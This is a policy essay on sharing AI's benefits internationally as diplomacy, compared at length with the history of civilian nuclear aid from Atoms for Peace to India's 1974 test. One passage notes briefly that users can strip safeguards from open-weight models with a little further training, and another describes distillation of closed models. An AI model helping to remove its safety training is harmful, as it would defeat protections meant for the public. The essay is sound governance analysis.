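# Sharing AI's Benefits as Diplomacy: The Nuclear Precedent and the Risk of Spreading Dangerous Capabilities

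## What benefit sharing is and the bargain behind it

Benefit sharing means giving other countries access to the economic or social benefits of a technology. One reason governments do it is diplomatic. A state that leads in a valuable technology offers others a share of it in return for their cooperation. Civilian nuclear power has the longest record of such bargains. After President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use in a 1953 speech, the United States, and then the Soviet Union and others, supplied reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully and, in many cases, to admit inspectors. The suppliers gained partners and insight into foreign nuclear programmes, but they also helped some recipients towards nuclear weapons.

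Some people now want a similar bargain for artificial intelligence. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and peace, argues that states will not widely accept binding limits on extreme AI risks unless the limits come with access. Its model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which combined restrictions with help for civilian programmes. Like nuclear technology, AI is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and harmful purposes. Sharing it therefore carries the same risk of diffusion, in which the capability reaches actors or uses the supplier did not intend.

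### What suppliers share, and why

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the most detailed overview of the options. It defines AI benefit sharing as "efforts to support and accelerate international access" to AI's gains, and sorts the options by the stage of production at which the sharing happens.

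The chain starts with development resources, which are the computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods needed to build AI. States could pool computing power, much as European governments pooled money for the CERN physics laboratory, or pay for developers in poorer countries to rent it. Next comes access to finished systems, through an application such as ChatGPT, an interface on which other firms build their own products, or a download. Governments can subsidise such access, though so far they have spent little on it. The US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. The chain ends with financial proceeds. Companies could pledge a share of exceptional profits, or governments could tax AI firms and raise their aid budgets.

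Money is the most flexible of these benefits and carries the least direct security risk, but rich countries have a poor record of giving it. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD members exceeded the UN target of 0.7 per cent of national income for aid. Chips and models may attract more political support because the supplier's own firms profit from them. But they do less good on their own, because a country without engineers gains little from chips, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access.

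The motives for sharing vary as much as the goods shared. Some advocates want faster growth in poor countries. Others want self-determination, so that a country can build, adopt and regulate AI without depending on foreigners. The third motive, which is behind the nuclear bargain and the AI offers that resemble it, is geopolitical. Dennis and colleagues identify four versions of it. Access can reward countries for adopting safety standards, and it can bind partners to the supplier's side of a rivalry. It can strengthen common defences, as when the United States shares satellite-tracking data, even with China, to prevent collisions in orbit. It can also ease a race by making defeat less harmful, although they warn that help that narrows the gap might instead persuade a lagging state that the race is worth entering.

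These motives can conflict. A recipient that comes to rely on foreign models loses some self-determination. Clare, Manning and Dennis observe in their summary of the GovAI report that a supplier with geopolitical aims may see that dependence as an advantage of the scheme.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object that "sharing" can be a polite word for dependency and that "benefits" hides where the profits came from. They add that earlier schemes for genetic resources and outer space rarely shifted power towards poorer countries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* makes safety part of the definition: sharing has to happen "under conditions of safety", and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities is one of its three pillars. This is a sensible policy aim but an awkward definition, because it would exclude the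 nuclear transfers that went wrong, which are the most instructive. The broader GovAI definition covers sharing whether or not it was safe.

### Why reactors and bombs overlap

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which contains a higher share of the isotope that splits easily than natural uranium does. The plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it further for weapons. Spent fuel contains plutonium, which reprocessing plants can separate out for use in new fuel or a bomb. Enrichment and reprocessing are together known as fuel-making. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (National Academies, 2009), a joint study by the American and Russian academies of science, states that a country that develops either process to secure its civilian supply also acquires the means to make weapons material.

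A reactor alone is therefore much less worrying than a reactor with a national fuel industry. A country that buys its fuel abroad and sends the spent fuel away has electricity but no ready route to a weapon. This is why so much nuclear diplomacy has tried to persuade states to buy fuel instead of making it, and why the academies treated assured supply as a non-proliferation measure. States have been hard to persuade. At a workshop the academies held in Vienna in 2007, participants from a range of countries rejected any agreement never to enrich or reprocess. They also said that an offer to take back spent fuel would tempt them more than a guarantee of fresh fuel, but most suppliers had not been offering to take it back.

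Civilian and weapons programs also overlap in the people they need. Unlike fuel shipments, which a supplier can stop, training cannot be taken back. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) defines peaceful nuclear cooperation as the transfer of technology, materials or know-how, and argues that even training scientists makes proliferation more likely. Other scholars have disputed how strong the effect is. The worry dates from the start of the policy, when the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, 1946), written for the US State Department, warned that passing on any part of American knowledge could speed up a rival's weapons effort.

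### Chips, weights and ways of sharing a model

Developers need compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips housed in data centres, to train AI models, and more of it to run them. A few firms dominate the supply of these chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced. The chips are also concentrated in a few places. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5.

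Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, so most of what a supplier can control depends on who holds them. Under hosted access, the weights stay with the developer and customers use the model over the internet. The developer can watch for abuse, limit use, update the safeguards or cut a customer off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. Open-weight models, which are released for download, have advantages for a poorer country, including privacy, adaptation to local languages and freedom from any one provider. But users can remove the safeguards with a little further training, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts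 thousands of text models that people have altered for that purpose.

Hosted access also lets capabilities leak, though more slowly. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and gains some of the stronger model's abilities without seeing its weights. American officials and companies accuse China of doing this on a large scale, which Beijing denies.

### Non-aligned, then and now

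During the Cold War, a non-aligned state belonged to neither the American nor the Soviet bloc. Twenty-five such states, with India, Egypt and Yugoslavia prominent among them, met in Belgrade in 1961 and founded what became the Non-Aligned Movement. They still dealt with both blocs, and India, for example, took aid from each.

In technology, non-alignment now means being committed to neither the United States nor China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that this position has become harder to hold because trade, finance and technology now tie most countries to both powers. According to *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Three weeks later the same minister was in Shanghai, making Kazakhstan a founding member of the World AI Cooperation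 Organization, which China inspired. Non-alignment used to mean staying out of both sides' groups, but Kazakhstan's version means joining both. The State Department objects that a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while it works in earnest on a competing vision.

### The bargain as two conditions

Two inequalities are enough to hold most of the argument. They are a deliberate simplification, and none of the works named above uses them in this form. The recipient accepts an offer if

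> r × B − C > O

B is the benefit to the recipient while supply lasts, and r, the supply reliability, is the chance that it lasts. C is what the recipient gives up by making the commitments the supplier asks for, such as admitting inspectors, forgoing fuel-making or keeping chips from a third country. O is the outside option, meaning what the recipient could get from another supplier or build itself if it refused.

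C is not multiplied by r because the recipient usually bears it whether or not the supplier delivers. A country that has closed its enrichment project or turned away a rival supplier cannot recover the lost years if shipments stop. Rearranging shows that a recipient should accept only if r > (C + O) / B. If the commitments and the outside option together are worth as much as the benefit, even a perfectly reliable supplier will not persuade the recipient.

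If anything, the formula overstates the value of a deal with an unreliable supplier. Dennis and colleagues note that a country that has planned around promised benefits may be more vulnerable after they are withdrawn than it was before the promise. If L is that loss, the left-hand side becomes r × B − (1 − r) × L − C, and each increase in reliability is worth more to the recipient than in the original formula.

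The supplier makes the offer if

> p × V − d × H − K > 0

Here p is the chance that the recipient keeps its commitments, and V is what that cooperation is worth to the supplier. H is the harm from a dangerous diffusion, K is the cost of providing the benefit, and d is how much the offer raises the chance of such a diffusion.

The word "added" matters because governments can already download capable models. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, and that other downloadable models did about as well. On that measure, hosted access to the closed model would have given a foreign government very little that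 it could not already download, so d was close to zero. The value of d rises with what *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and the cheap or open alternatives.

Sharing might even reduce the risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing off access without offering an alternative drives demand towards unsupervised channels. The evidence is indirect, mostly signs that users switch to compressed copies of models or to foreign services, and it doesn't measure any resulting harm. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it has a nuclear parallel. A state may accept inspectors along with a reactor when it would otherwise have built its own facilities without inspection.

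The two conditions are linked, because good alternatives raise O, which makes the recipient harder to win over, and lower d, which makes the offer safer. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that, in a November 2026 brief, the UN's scientific panel on AI said many countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build narrower ones of their own, which would make O fairly high for them. If that is right, the safest offers will often win the least cooperation. Where the frontier premium is large, the offer is a powerful inducement, but the supplier also has the most reason to hesitate.

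Other objections to benefit sharing also fit these terms. Of the five that Dennis and colleagues list, redundancy (the market would spread the benefits anyway) amounts to a high O, and the worry that sharing may increase risks is the d × H term. Coercion is harder to place, because the supplier may count under V the same dependence that the recipient fears as a loss.

### The off switch

The forms of sharing differ most in what the supplier can still do after delivery.

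| Offer | What the supplier can still do afterwards | What may spread |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a model | Monitor, limit, update or end it | Answers for distillation; misuse that slips past the safeguards |
| Rented compute in a data centre | End the rental | Models the customer has already trained |
| Reactor fuel | Withhold the next load | Little, if the recipient cannot enrich or reprocess |
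| Chips shipped abroad | Withhold support and further shipments | Computing power for other users or purposes |
| Open weights | Nothing, for copies already downloaded | The whole model, with removable safeguards |
| Training of scientists | Nothing | Know-how |

A supplier worried about diffusion will find the top of the table most attractive. A benefit that can be switched off lowers d and probably raises p, since a recipient that breaks its word has something to lose. But it also lowers r. In June 2026, less than two weeks after the AI company Anthropic extended access to its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Washington later lifted the order. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the episode is a reminder that much of the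 world's access to frontier AI depends on American decisions. Access could stop even if no partner had broken a promise, and a careful government will take that into account when it estimates r.

The same fear arises with nuclear fuel. In a footnote, the National Academies study conceded that the United States would have difficulty persuading other nations to trust its promises to supply fuel, citing the American record on the supercollider (a cancelled particle accelerator) and the international space station.

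The recipient cares less about whether access can be cut off than about who can do it and on what grounds. A supplier that could cut off access only for a proven breach would keep much of the protection and give up less reliability. The academies considered several arrangements of this kind, including international backup supplies and jointly owned fuel plants, and had one encouraging case. After Kazakhstan joined a Russian-run international enrichment centre at Angarsk, it indicated that it no longer wanted its own enrichment plant. The academies also warned that multinational plants can leak sensitive know-how through their staff, so a badly designed arrangement for raising r can also raise d.

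## From nuclear secrecy to Atoms for Peace, 1945–1957

For the first eight years after Hiroshima, the United States largely kept its nuclear knowledge and materials at home rather than sharing their benefits. It offered to hand the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry to an international body, but the Soviet Union refused the terms.

But the idea of a bargain was there from the beginning. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada, the three countries that had worked on the bomb, declared that no nation could keep a monopoly on it. As Davenport (2022) recounts in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, a review of Elisabeth Röhrlich's history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), they also supported spreading peaceful nuclear technology, but said they would withhold certain knowledge until safeguards, which nobody had yet worked out, were in place.

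### One industry for power and bombs

In January 1946 the State Department asked five consultants how to control atomic energy internationally. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. They reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command. The Acheson–Lilienthal report (*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is the one cited earlier for its warning about passing on American knowledge. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country one year out of five.

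The consultants' main claim was that work on nuclear power and work on bombs are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If every country ran its own nuclear industry and merely promised not to make weapons, each would have only its neighbours' promises to rely on, and fear that a rival was cheating would give it a reason to cheat too.

The consultants first considered inspection, the obvious remedy, but unanimously rejected it as a sole safeguard. A single plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of the country's scientists. The inspectors would also have to understand the technology as well as the people running it, since they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants thought that people that able would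 not want a job that consisted of policing others.

So they proposed an international authority that would own and run the dangerous activities, including uranium mines and the reactors that produce plutonium, while leaving safer work to nations and private firms. This would make inspection much easier, because any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to find out whether it was for peaceful purposes. The authority would also develop peaceful uses, partly to attract good scientists and keep up with the field. The IAEA was later given both promotion and control, but without the ownership that was supposed to make control workable.

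### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept most of it but added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official history, explains that the Acheson–Lilienthal group had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States offered to destroy its bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one.

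Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and then discuss how to verify the ban. Baruch's plan would have stopped the Soviet programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have had to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviets. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

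Baruch's plan would probably have failed even if he had not attacked the veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, notes that in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb. The two men added international inspection to the Soviet proposal after the Americans criticised it for having none. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. American officials disagreed about the veto, but they never considered concessions on the rest of the plan, because they were counting on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe.

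### Denial, and why it failed

While the diplomats argued, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The law prohibited exports of plutonium and enriched uranium and barred Americans from taking part in producing them abroad. It also stopped all exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards existed, which became unlikely once the Baruch Plan failed. Passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be punished by death, and passing it on to help a foreign nation could be punished by up to twenty years in prison.

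The Act made no exception for Britain and Canada, whose scientists had helped to design the bomb. Britain continued alone and tested its own weapon in 1952. Christopher Hinton, one of its leading nuclear engineers, thought the cut-off useful because it would make the British think for themselves. In 1951 Congress loosened the restrictions slightly with *Public Law 235*, which allowed certain restricted data to be shared with other nations if the President approved and informed a congressional committee.

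Denial also failed to hold back the Soviet Union for as long as Washington expected. In a 1949 intelligence report, cited in Asterisk, American analysts estimated that the Soviets would most likely have their first bomb in mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one within months.

Reactors were spreading as well. Norway and the Netherlands had a joint research reactor running by 1951, and Britain and Canada had their own reactor programmes. The Soviet Union connected a small nuclear power station to the grid in 1954, and in January 1955 it offered research reactors to China and several Eastern European countries. Countries that the United States refused were increasingly likely to find another supplier, so each refusal did less to prevent the technology from spreading and lost the United States more goodwill.

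The pressure to say something new in public came from a panel of State Department consultants, which gave the incoming administration a bleak account of the arms race in January 1953. NuclearPolicy101's lecture *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) describes the panel's worry that either power might start a preventive war to stop the other from building a stockpile big enough for a "knockout blow". The panel wanted the government to be more candid with the public about the danger. Eisenhower's staff spent much of the year drafting a candid speech, but the drafts were so grim that he asked for something hopeful to go with them.

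### The speech and its pool

Eisenhower gave the speech *Atoms for Peace* (1953) to the UN General Assembly on 8 December. He disclosed that the United States had set off 42 test explosions since 1945, and he conceded that its monopoly was over and that the knowledge would eventually spread to others, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would store and guard this "bank" and allot material from it for medicine, farming and research, and above all for electricity in "power-starved areas of the world".

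The pool was meant as arms control. Material in it couldn't go into a bomb, and because the American stockpile was much larger, equal contributions would have taken a greater share of the Soviet one. According to Davenport, Eisenhower hoped to press Moscow into giving up enough material to limit its future arsenal. He also presented the plan as a way around the dispute that had defeated Baruch's plan, since governments could begin without first agreeing on worldwide inspection.

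State Department planners saw that the difficulty of securing the pool depended on its size. A small pool would be fairly easy to protect, because every nuclear power would keep its own stockpile in case somebody seized the common one. A large pool would raise much more serious security questions, close to those of a full control plan. But a pool small enough to avoid these questions would also have been too small to limit anyone's arsenal.

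The Soviet Union agreed to talks on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal, but it wanted them to cover an unconditional pledge not to use nuclear weapons, which the United States would not give. During the negotiations over the new International Atomic Energy Agency, the Americans dropped the idea of a stockpile supplied by both sides, which was the part of the plan meant to reduce weapons. The plan to spread reactors went ahead. The United States still offered the agency uranium when it opened, and the agency could pass material on to its members, but most countries went directly to a supplier government.

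### What Washington hoped to gain

Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, argues that, besides its announced purpose, Eisenhower's speech was an attempt to make nuclear development legitimate despite its risks, to turn public attention from military to peaceful uses of the atom, and to shape the emerging world order. Documents from the time support this, particularly on influence. Gerard Smith, who handled atomic affairs at the State Department, discussed building a power reactor in Puerto Rico with foreign participation. He expected the reaction from Latin America to be "tremendously favorable" if the project also helped countries there towards reactors of their own. He thought such gains might justify declassifying some information, and he liked that the reactor would stay under American control.

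Officials also had the American public in mind. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme, spoke of energy "too cheap to meter". The Science History Institute's *Atoms for Peace* describes how Walt Disney presented the atom as a friend. But in private, when the National Security Council discussed peaceful uses in 1957, Strauss saw no sense in proposing inspections to keep plutonium out of weapons if the United States intended to put the same plutonium into weapons itself.

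Under the 1946 Act, the government owned every plant that could make enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private companies to own reactors under licence. American manufacturers had good reason to look for buyers abroad, because their customers at home had plenty of cheap coal.

### Section 123 and the Geneva conference

Section 123 of the 1954 Act, "Cooperation With Other Nations", also allowed nuclear cooperation with a foreign government only under a formal agreement. Americans still call these 123 agreements. The partner had to guarantee that it would not use what it received for weapons or any other military purpose, or pass it on without authorisation. The President had to find in writing that the deal would not create an unreasonable risk to American security. The agreement then went before a congressional committee for thirty days.

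This reversed the approach of the 1946 Act, under which Congress would share nothing until the whole world agreed on safeguards. Now each recipient could qualify separately by making promises to the United States. Section 123 left each agreement to set out how those promises would be checked. Congress was more careful with secret information. Section 141 of the 1954 Act still barred exchanges of restricted data until international safeguards existed, though it now allowed authorised exceptions. A separate section provided for the international pool, which never came about.

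Countries began sharing the information in August 1955, at a large United Nations scientific conference in Geneva. The United States had proposed the conference. The physicist Isidor Rabi wrote the prospectus, and officials worked through the practical details in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Proposed Scientific Conference* (1954). Scientists from more than seventy countries presented over a thousand papers, many on previously secret work, including the chemistry of separating plutonium from spent fuel. The Americans also built a working research reactor on the site and sold it to Switzerland afterwards. One American scientist left thinking that the Cold War would now be less about weapons than about technological advances.

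A small group of experts, including Soviets, stayed on to discuss how to stop recipients from diverting material. A report to the Atomic Energy Commission on such talks lists ideas including strict accounting at every stage of handling, a 5 per cent limit on the enrichment of most power-reactor fuel, far too low for a bomb, and mixing a radioactive tracer into the fuel so that inspectors could follow it.

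### Who saw the danger

Some of the clearest warnings came from outside the American programme. In the spring of 1954 Molotov told John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, that power reactors would produce bomb material while they made electricity, so Atoms for Peace could increase the world's supply of it. Moscow had reasons to criticise an American initiative, but Molotov was right about the physics. In the autumn of 1955 Baruch told Dulles that the problem of controlling peaceful uses seemed to have been forgotten.

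In a State Department memorandum that October, *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955), Philip Farley assured Dulles that power reactors could still be controlled in the right circumstances, and that the Soviets shared the US interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. He then heard a less reassuring view from Harold Knapp, an analyst at the Atomic Energy Commission.

Knapp thought the main threat would come from the spread of reactors and of plutonium separation, and he wasn't much worried about the uranium that the United States would send abroad. He wrote that any reasonably industrialised country could now learn from published work how to build a separation plant for about half a million dollars, and could build a reactor to feed it for 10 to 15 million. Together they might yield around 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for three bombs like the one dropped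 on Nagasaki. He named the Netherlands, Israel and Argentina as places where the threat was "not remote". He also planned to ask Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, how much scientists would learn about designing a bomb from studying advanced reactors.

So ignorance doesn't explain the policy. Some officials believed that inspectors could manage the risk. Others, including several leading figures Röhrlich discusses, thought that nobody could stop the bomb from spreading. On that view, sharing seemed to do little harm, because a country bound to get the bomb eventually might as well get its reactors from a friend. This was too pessimistic, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. If most countries could still choose whether to build the bomb, help that made it easier to build mattered more than the pessimists supposed.

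### An agency with two jobs

Governments approved the statute of the IAEA unanimously in October 1956, and the agency opened in Vienna the following year. American officials had done much of the planning and drafting. The statute directed the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance did not serve any military purpose.

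The agency's inspection role owed a lot to its role in sharing nuclear technology. Davenport writes that the prospect of distributing nuclear material made negotiators see the risk of diversion, and so the need for safeguards. Many developing countries, notably India, suspected that the great powers wanted inspections to limit their access to the technology. Inspections were easier for these countries to accept because they came with a promise of help, and suppliers could help more easily with inspections in place. Without both inspections and assistance, the agency would probably not have attracted or kept its members.

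The compromise that created the IAEA left it with a weak inspectorate. In 1946 the American experts had insisted that inspection alone would fail, and Baruch had insisted that violators face swift punishment. The IAEA did not own dangerous plants and had no automatic penalties. It had to check only nuclear help that went through the agency or that the parties asked it to supervise, and most help went directly from one government to another. Röhrlich attributes the weak system to states adopting the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The agency hired its first inspector two years after it was founded and carried out its first inspection in 1962.

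## What civilian nuclear aid won and what it spread, 1955–1974

The United States had almost finished giving away research reactors by the time the IAEA began inspections. Until then, and for years afterwards, the terms of nuclear aid depended on what each supplier could get each customer to accept. Some customers let inspectors in, but India gave Canada only a one-sentence promise to use a research reactor peacefully. In 1974, India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from that reactor.

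### The size of the programme

When the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran in 1957, officials told Congress little more than that it resembled the agreements with 35 other countries. Fuhrmann notes in his 2008 doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, that nobody at the only hearing on the agreement asked whether it was a good idea.

*Foreign Nuclear Energy Programs* (1975), an audit for Congress by the US General Accounting Office, lists research-reactor grants totalling about $9 million to 26 countries, from West Germany and Japan to Colombia and South Vietnam. Washington paid no more than half the cost of a reactor and never more than $350,000. The government's Export-Import Bank authorised far more in loans, $2.1 billion for foreign nuclear projects between 1958 and 1974, nearly all of it to build or fuel 42 power plants.

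The United States also trained several thousand foreigners, most of them around the early 1960s. GAO's *Difficulties in Determining if Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979) found that they received only unclassified information, but by then that included a good deal about making bomb material. A few hundred studied key technologies such as enrichment and reprocessing. The IAEA sponsored 65 fellowships in reprocessing between 1958 and 1976, hosted by 11 countries. GAO concluded that nobody could accurately estimate how much the training had contributed to the spread of weapons, because the intentions of the trainees and their governments could not be known.

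### Why suppliers supplied

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democratic suppliers also favoured other democracies. Concern about the spread of weapons explained very little about who received help.

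Fuhrmann also found in his thesis that countries trying to build nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civilian help, so suppliers were not steering it away from the riskiest customers. He suspects that these countries wanted nuclear technology more than others did, and that some of them hid their aims. Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, did not make a country more likely to receive help.

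Agreements are a rough measure of aid, since some led to large projects and others to almost nothing. Fuhrmann's statistics also cover what suppliers wanted when they signed, not whether they got it. His case studies of American aid to Iran, Soviet aid to Libya and Canadian aid to India are more useful here, but he chose them because they fitted his theory of motives, and three cases are too few to show how often suppliers got what they wanted.

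### Signatures, inspectors and friends

Dozens of governments signed nuclear aid agreements within a few years, and each agreement with the United States brought a promise of peaceful use and a possible customer for American reactors. A history by the NRC, the American nuclear safety regulator, reports that American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and enriched uranium, outsold foreign designs by two to one. Officials liked these sales for security as well as commercial reasons, because customers who needed American fuel had to accept safeguards with it.

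Inspection rights were harder to win. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme, objected that the IAEA's controls would apply to countries that asked for help but not to those that did not need it. He had a point, and India had other potential suppliers, including France, which was offering it power reactors without safeguards in the early 1960s. According to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, India chose American reactors with some safeguards over the French ones because the Americans also offered a cheap loan. GAO puts the loan, for a power station at Tarapur, at $72 million. Tarapur was the only nuclear power project the American aid agency ever financed.

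Tarapur is the clearest case from these years of a supplier gaining inspection rights in exchange for nuclear aid. The aid had to be attractive enough to beat a rival offer with fewer conditions. Canada also got better inspection terms over time. India accepted Canadian inspections at its first Rajasthan power reactor in 1963, and IAEA inspections at the second in 1966. But these rights covered one plant at a time, so India could let inspectors into Rajasthan while running its older Canadian research reactor almost unchecked.

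The United States sometimes gave up inspection to please friendly governments. When it agreed to help Euratom, the atomic energy community of six Western European countries, it let Euratom run its own safeguards under agreed principles. State Department officials expected complaints from countries that had accepted stricter terms. The head of the IAEA thought his agency should run the safeguards.

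Lasting alignment was the rarest gain from civilian nuclear aid. Canadian officials hoped for it when they offered India a reactor. In 1955 Jules Léger, a senior diplomat, wrote that he could think of no step that would do more for relations with India, and his minister, Lester Pearson, hoped to steer India's energies in directions friendly to the West. Canadian officials also feared that the Soviet Union would supply a reactor if Canada did not. India drew closer to Moscow anyway, first after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev visited in 1955 and then more decisively after 1966, when it fell out with Canada over Vietnam. Fuhrmann finds that by then Canadian officials were continuing nuclear aid partly because stopping it would have damaged relations further.

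The United States had a firmer friend in the Shah of Iran. In the mid-1970s it planned to sell him as many as eight power reactors, and officials wrote in a report that they hoped the sales would secure "an enduring relationship under this or successor regimes". The relationship collapsed when a new regime took over in 1979. Before that, American nuclear diplomacy did win one real concession. Talks had stalled over the US demand for a say in any reprocessing of American fuel, and they resumed in 1977 after Iran gave up its plan for a reprocessing plant. The United States had only offered the power reactors at that point, so the Shah could still lose them by refusing.

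The Soviet Union wanted a new partner on the Mediterranean after Egypt expelled its advisers in 1972, and in 1975 it agreed to supply Libya with a research reactor. Libya ratified the NPT in the same month, and some observers suspect that Moscow had made this a condition. The Soviets also imposed strict safeguards, but they had less influence over Muammar Qaddafi's foreign policy. His quarrels with neighbours alarmed them, and after Mikhail Gorbachev began mending relations with Washington, plans for two Soviet power reactors in Libya lapsed in 1986.

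In Iran and Libya, nuclear cooperation began when relations were warming and ended when they cooled. This supports Fuhrmann's claim that suppliers help their friends, but is weak evidence that the help created the friendships. Western Europe stayed aligned with the United States, but the presence of American troops and a shared fear of the Soviet Union could also explain that. Even there, goodwill was limited. According to the NRC's history, by the early 1970s some allies were refusing to share their technical information or demanding payment for it, and American officials were calling US nuclear assistance programmes "essentially moribund".

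### India: from CIRUS to the 1974 test

Canada and India signed their reactor agreement on 28 April 1956. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay for the design, manufactured parts and supervisors and would train Indian staff, while India would provide the site, labour and local materials. The Canadian anti-nuclear group CCNR (1996) puts the total cost at about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million as foreign aid. The reactor started up at Trombay, near Bombay, in July 1960. CIRUS stands for Canada, India, Reactor and United States.

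The United States contributed heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms are heavier than normal. It slows the neutrons in a reactor while absorbing very few, so the reactor can run on unenriched uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission approved the sale of 11 short tons at $28 a pound, according to its minutes, in addition to ten tons it had already authorised. The commissioners determined that the sale was in the interest of national security.

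This design suited India because India could make the fuel itself, so no foreign supplier could shut the reactor down by withholding enriched uranium. It also suited anyone who wanted plutonium, which is best for weapons when operators remove the fuel early. A reactor burning natural uranium typically makes about a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. CIRUS produced 40 megawatts, so it could make about 10 kilograms in 250 days at full power. By the estimate Harold Knapp gave American officials in 1955, that was enough for at least one bomb.

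The safeguards consisted mainly of India's promise to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not yet exist. Canadian officials trusted India because it was a democracy and a fellow member of the Commonwealth. They also had little bargaining power. According to a secret American memorandum in the National Security Archive, they feared that the reactor would fail unless Canadian advisers and fuel were there at startup, and that Canada would be blamed. They felt they had to reach an agreement, and the American official who wrote the memorandum deplored any weakening of safeguards.

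India still needed a way to get the plutonium out of the spent fuel. In 1959 it bought designs for a reprocessing plant from Vitro International, an American firm whose parent company had worked on a plutonium plant for the American weapons programme. The sale was legal because the United States had declassified the process, and hardly anyone objected at the time. Indian engineers then built the plant themselves, so no supplier had a right to inspect it.

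Indian scientists had also learned plutonium chemistry from foreigners. According to India's Department of Atomic Energy, its plutonium laboratory at Trombay, which opened in 1958, had a British head from the Harwell nuclear laboratory and a staff that included a former student of Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium. The reprocessing plant separated India's first weapon-grade plutonium from CIRUS fuel in 1964. China tested its first bomb in October of that year, two years after beating India in a border war, and Indian interest in a weapon grew.

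Canada had plenty of warning. A 1965 briefing for Pearson, by then prime minister, said that since the summer of 1963 India had been running CIRUS to produce as much weapon-grade plutonium as possible. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022) reports that Canadian inspectors visited the reactor in June 1968 and came away worried by data that suggested work towards a nuclear device. National Security Archive's *Canada "Unsettled" by 1968 Discovery that India Might be Developing "Nuclear Device"* shows that the two sides disagreed about peaceful explosions. India insisted that it could use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions, which some engineers then wanted to use for digging canals and mines. American officials regarded a peaceful explosive as practically the same as a weapon.

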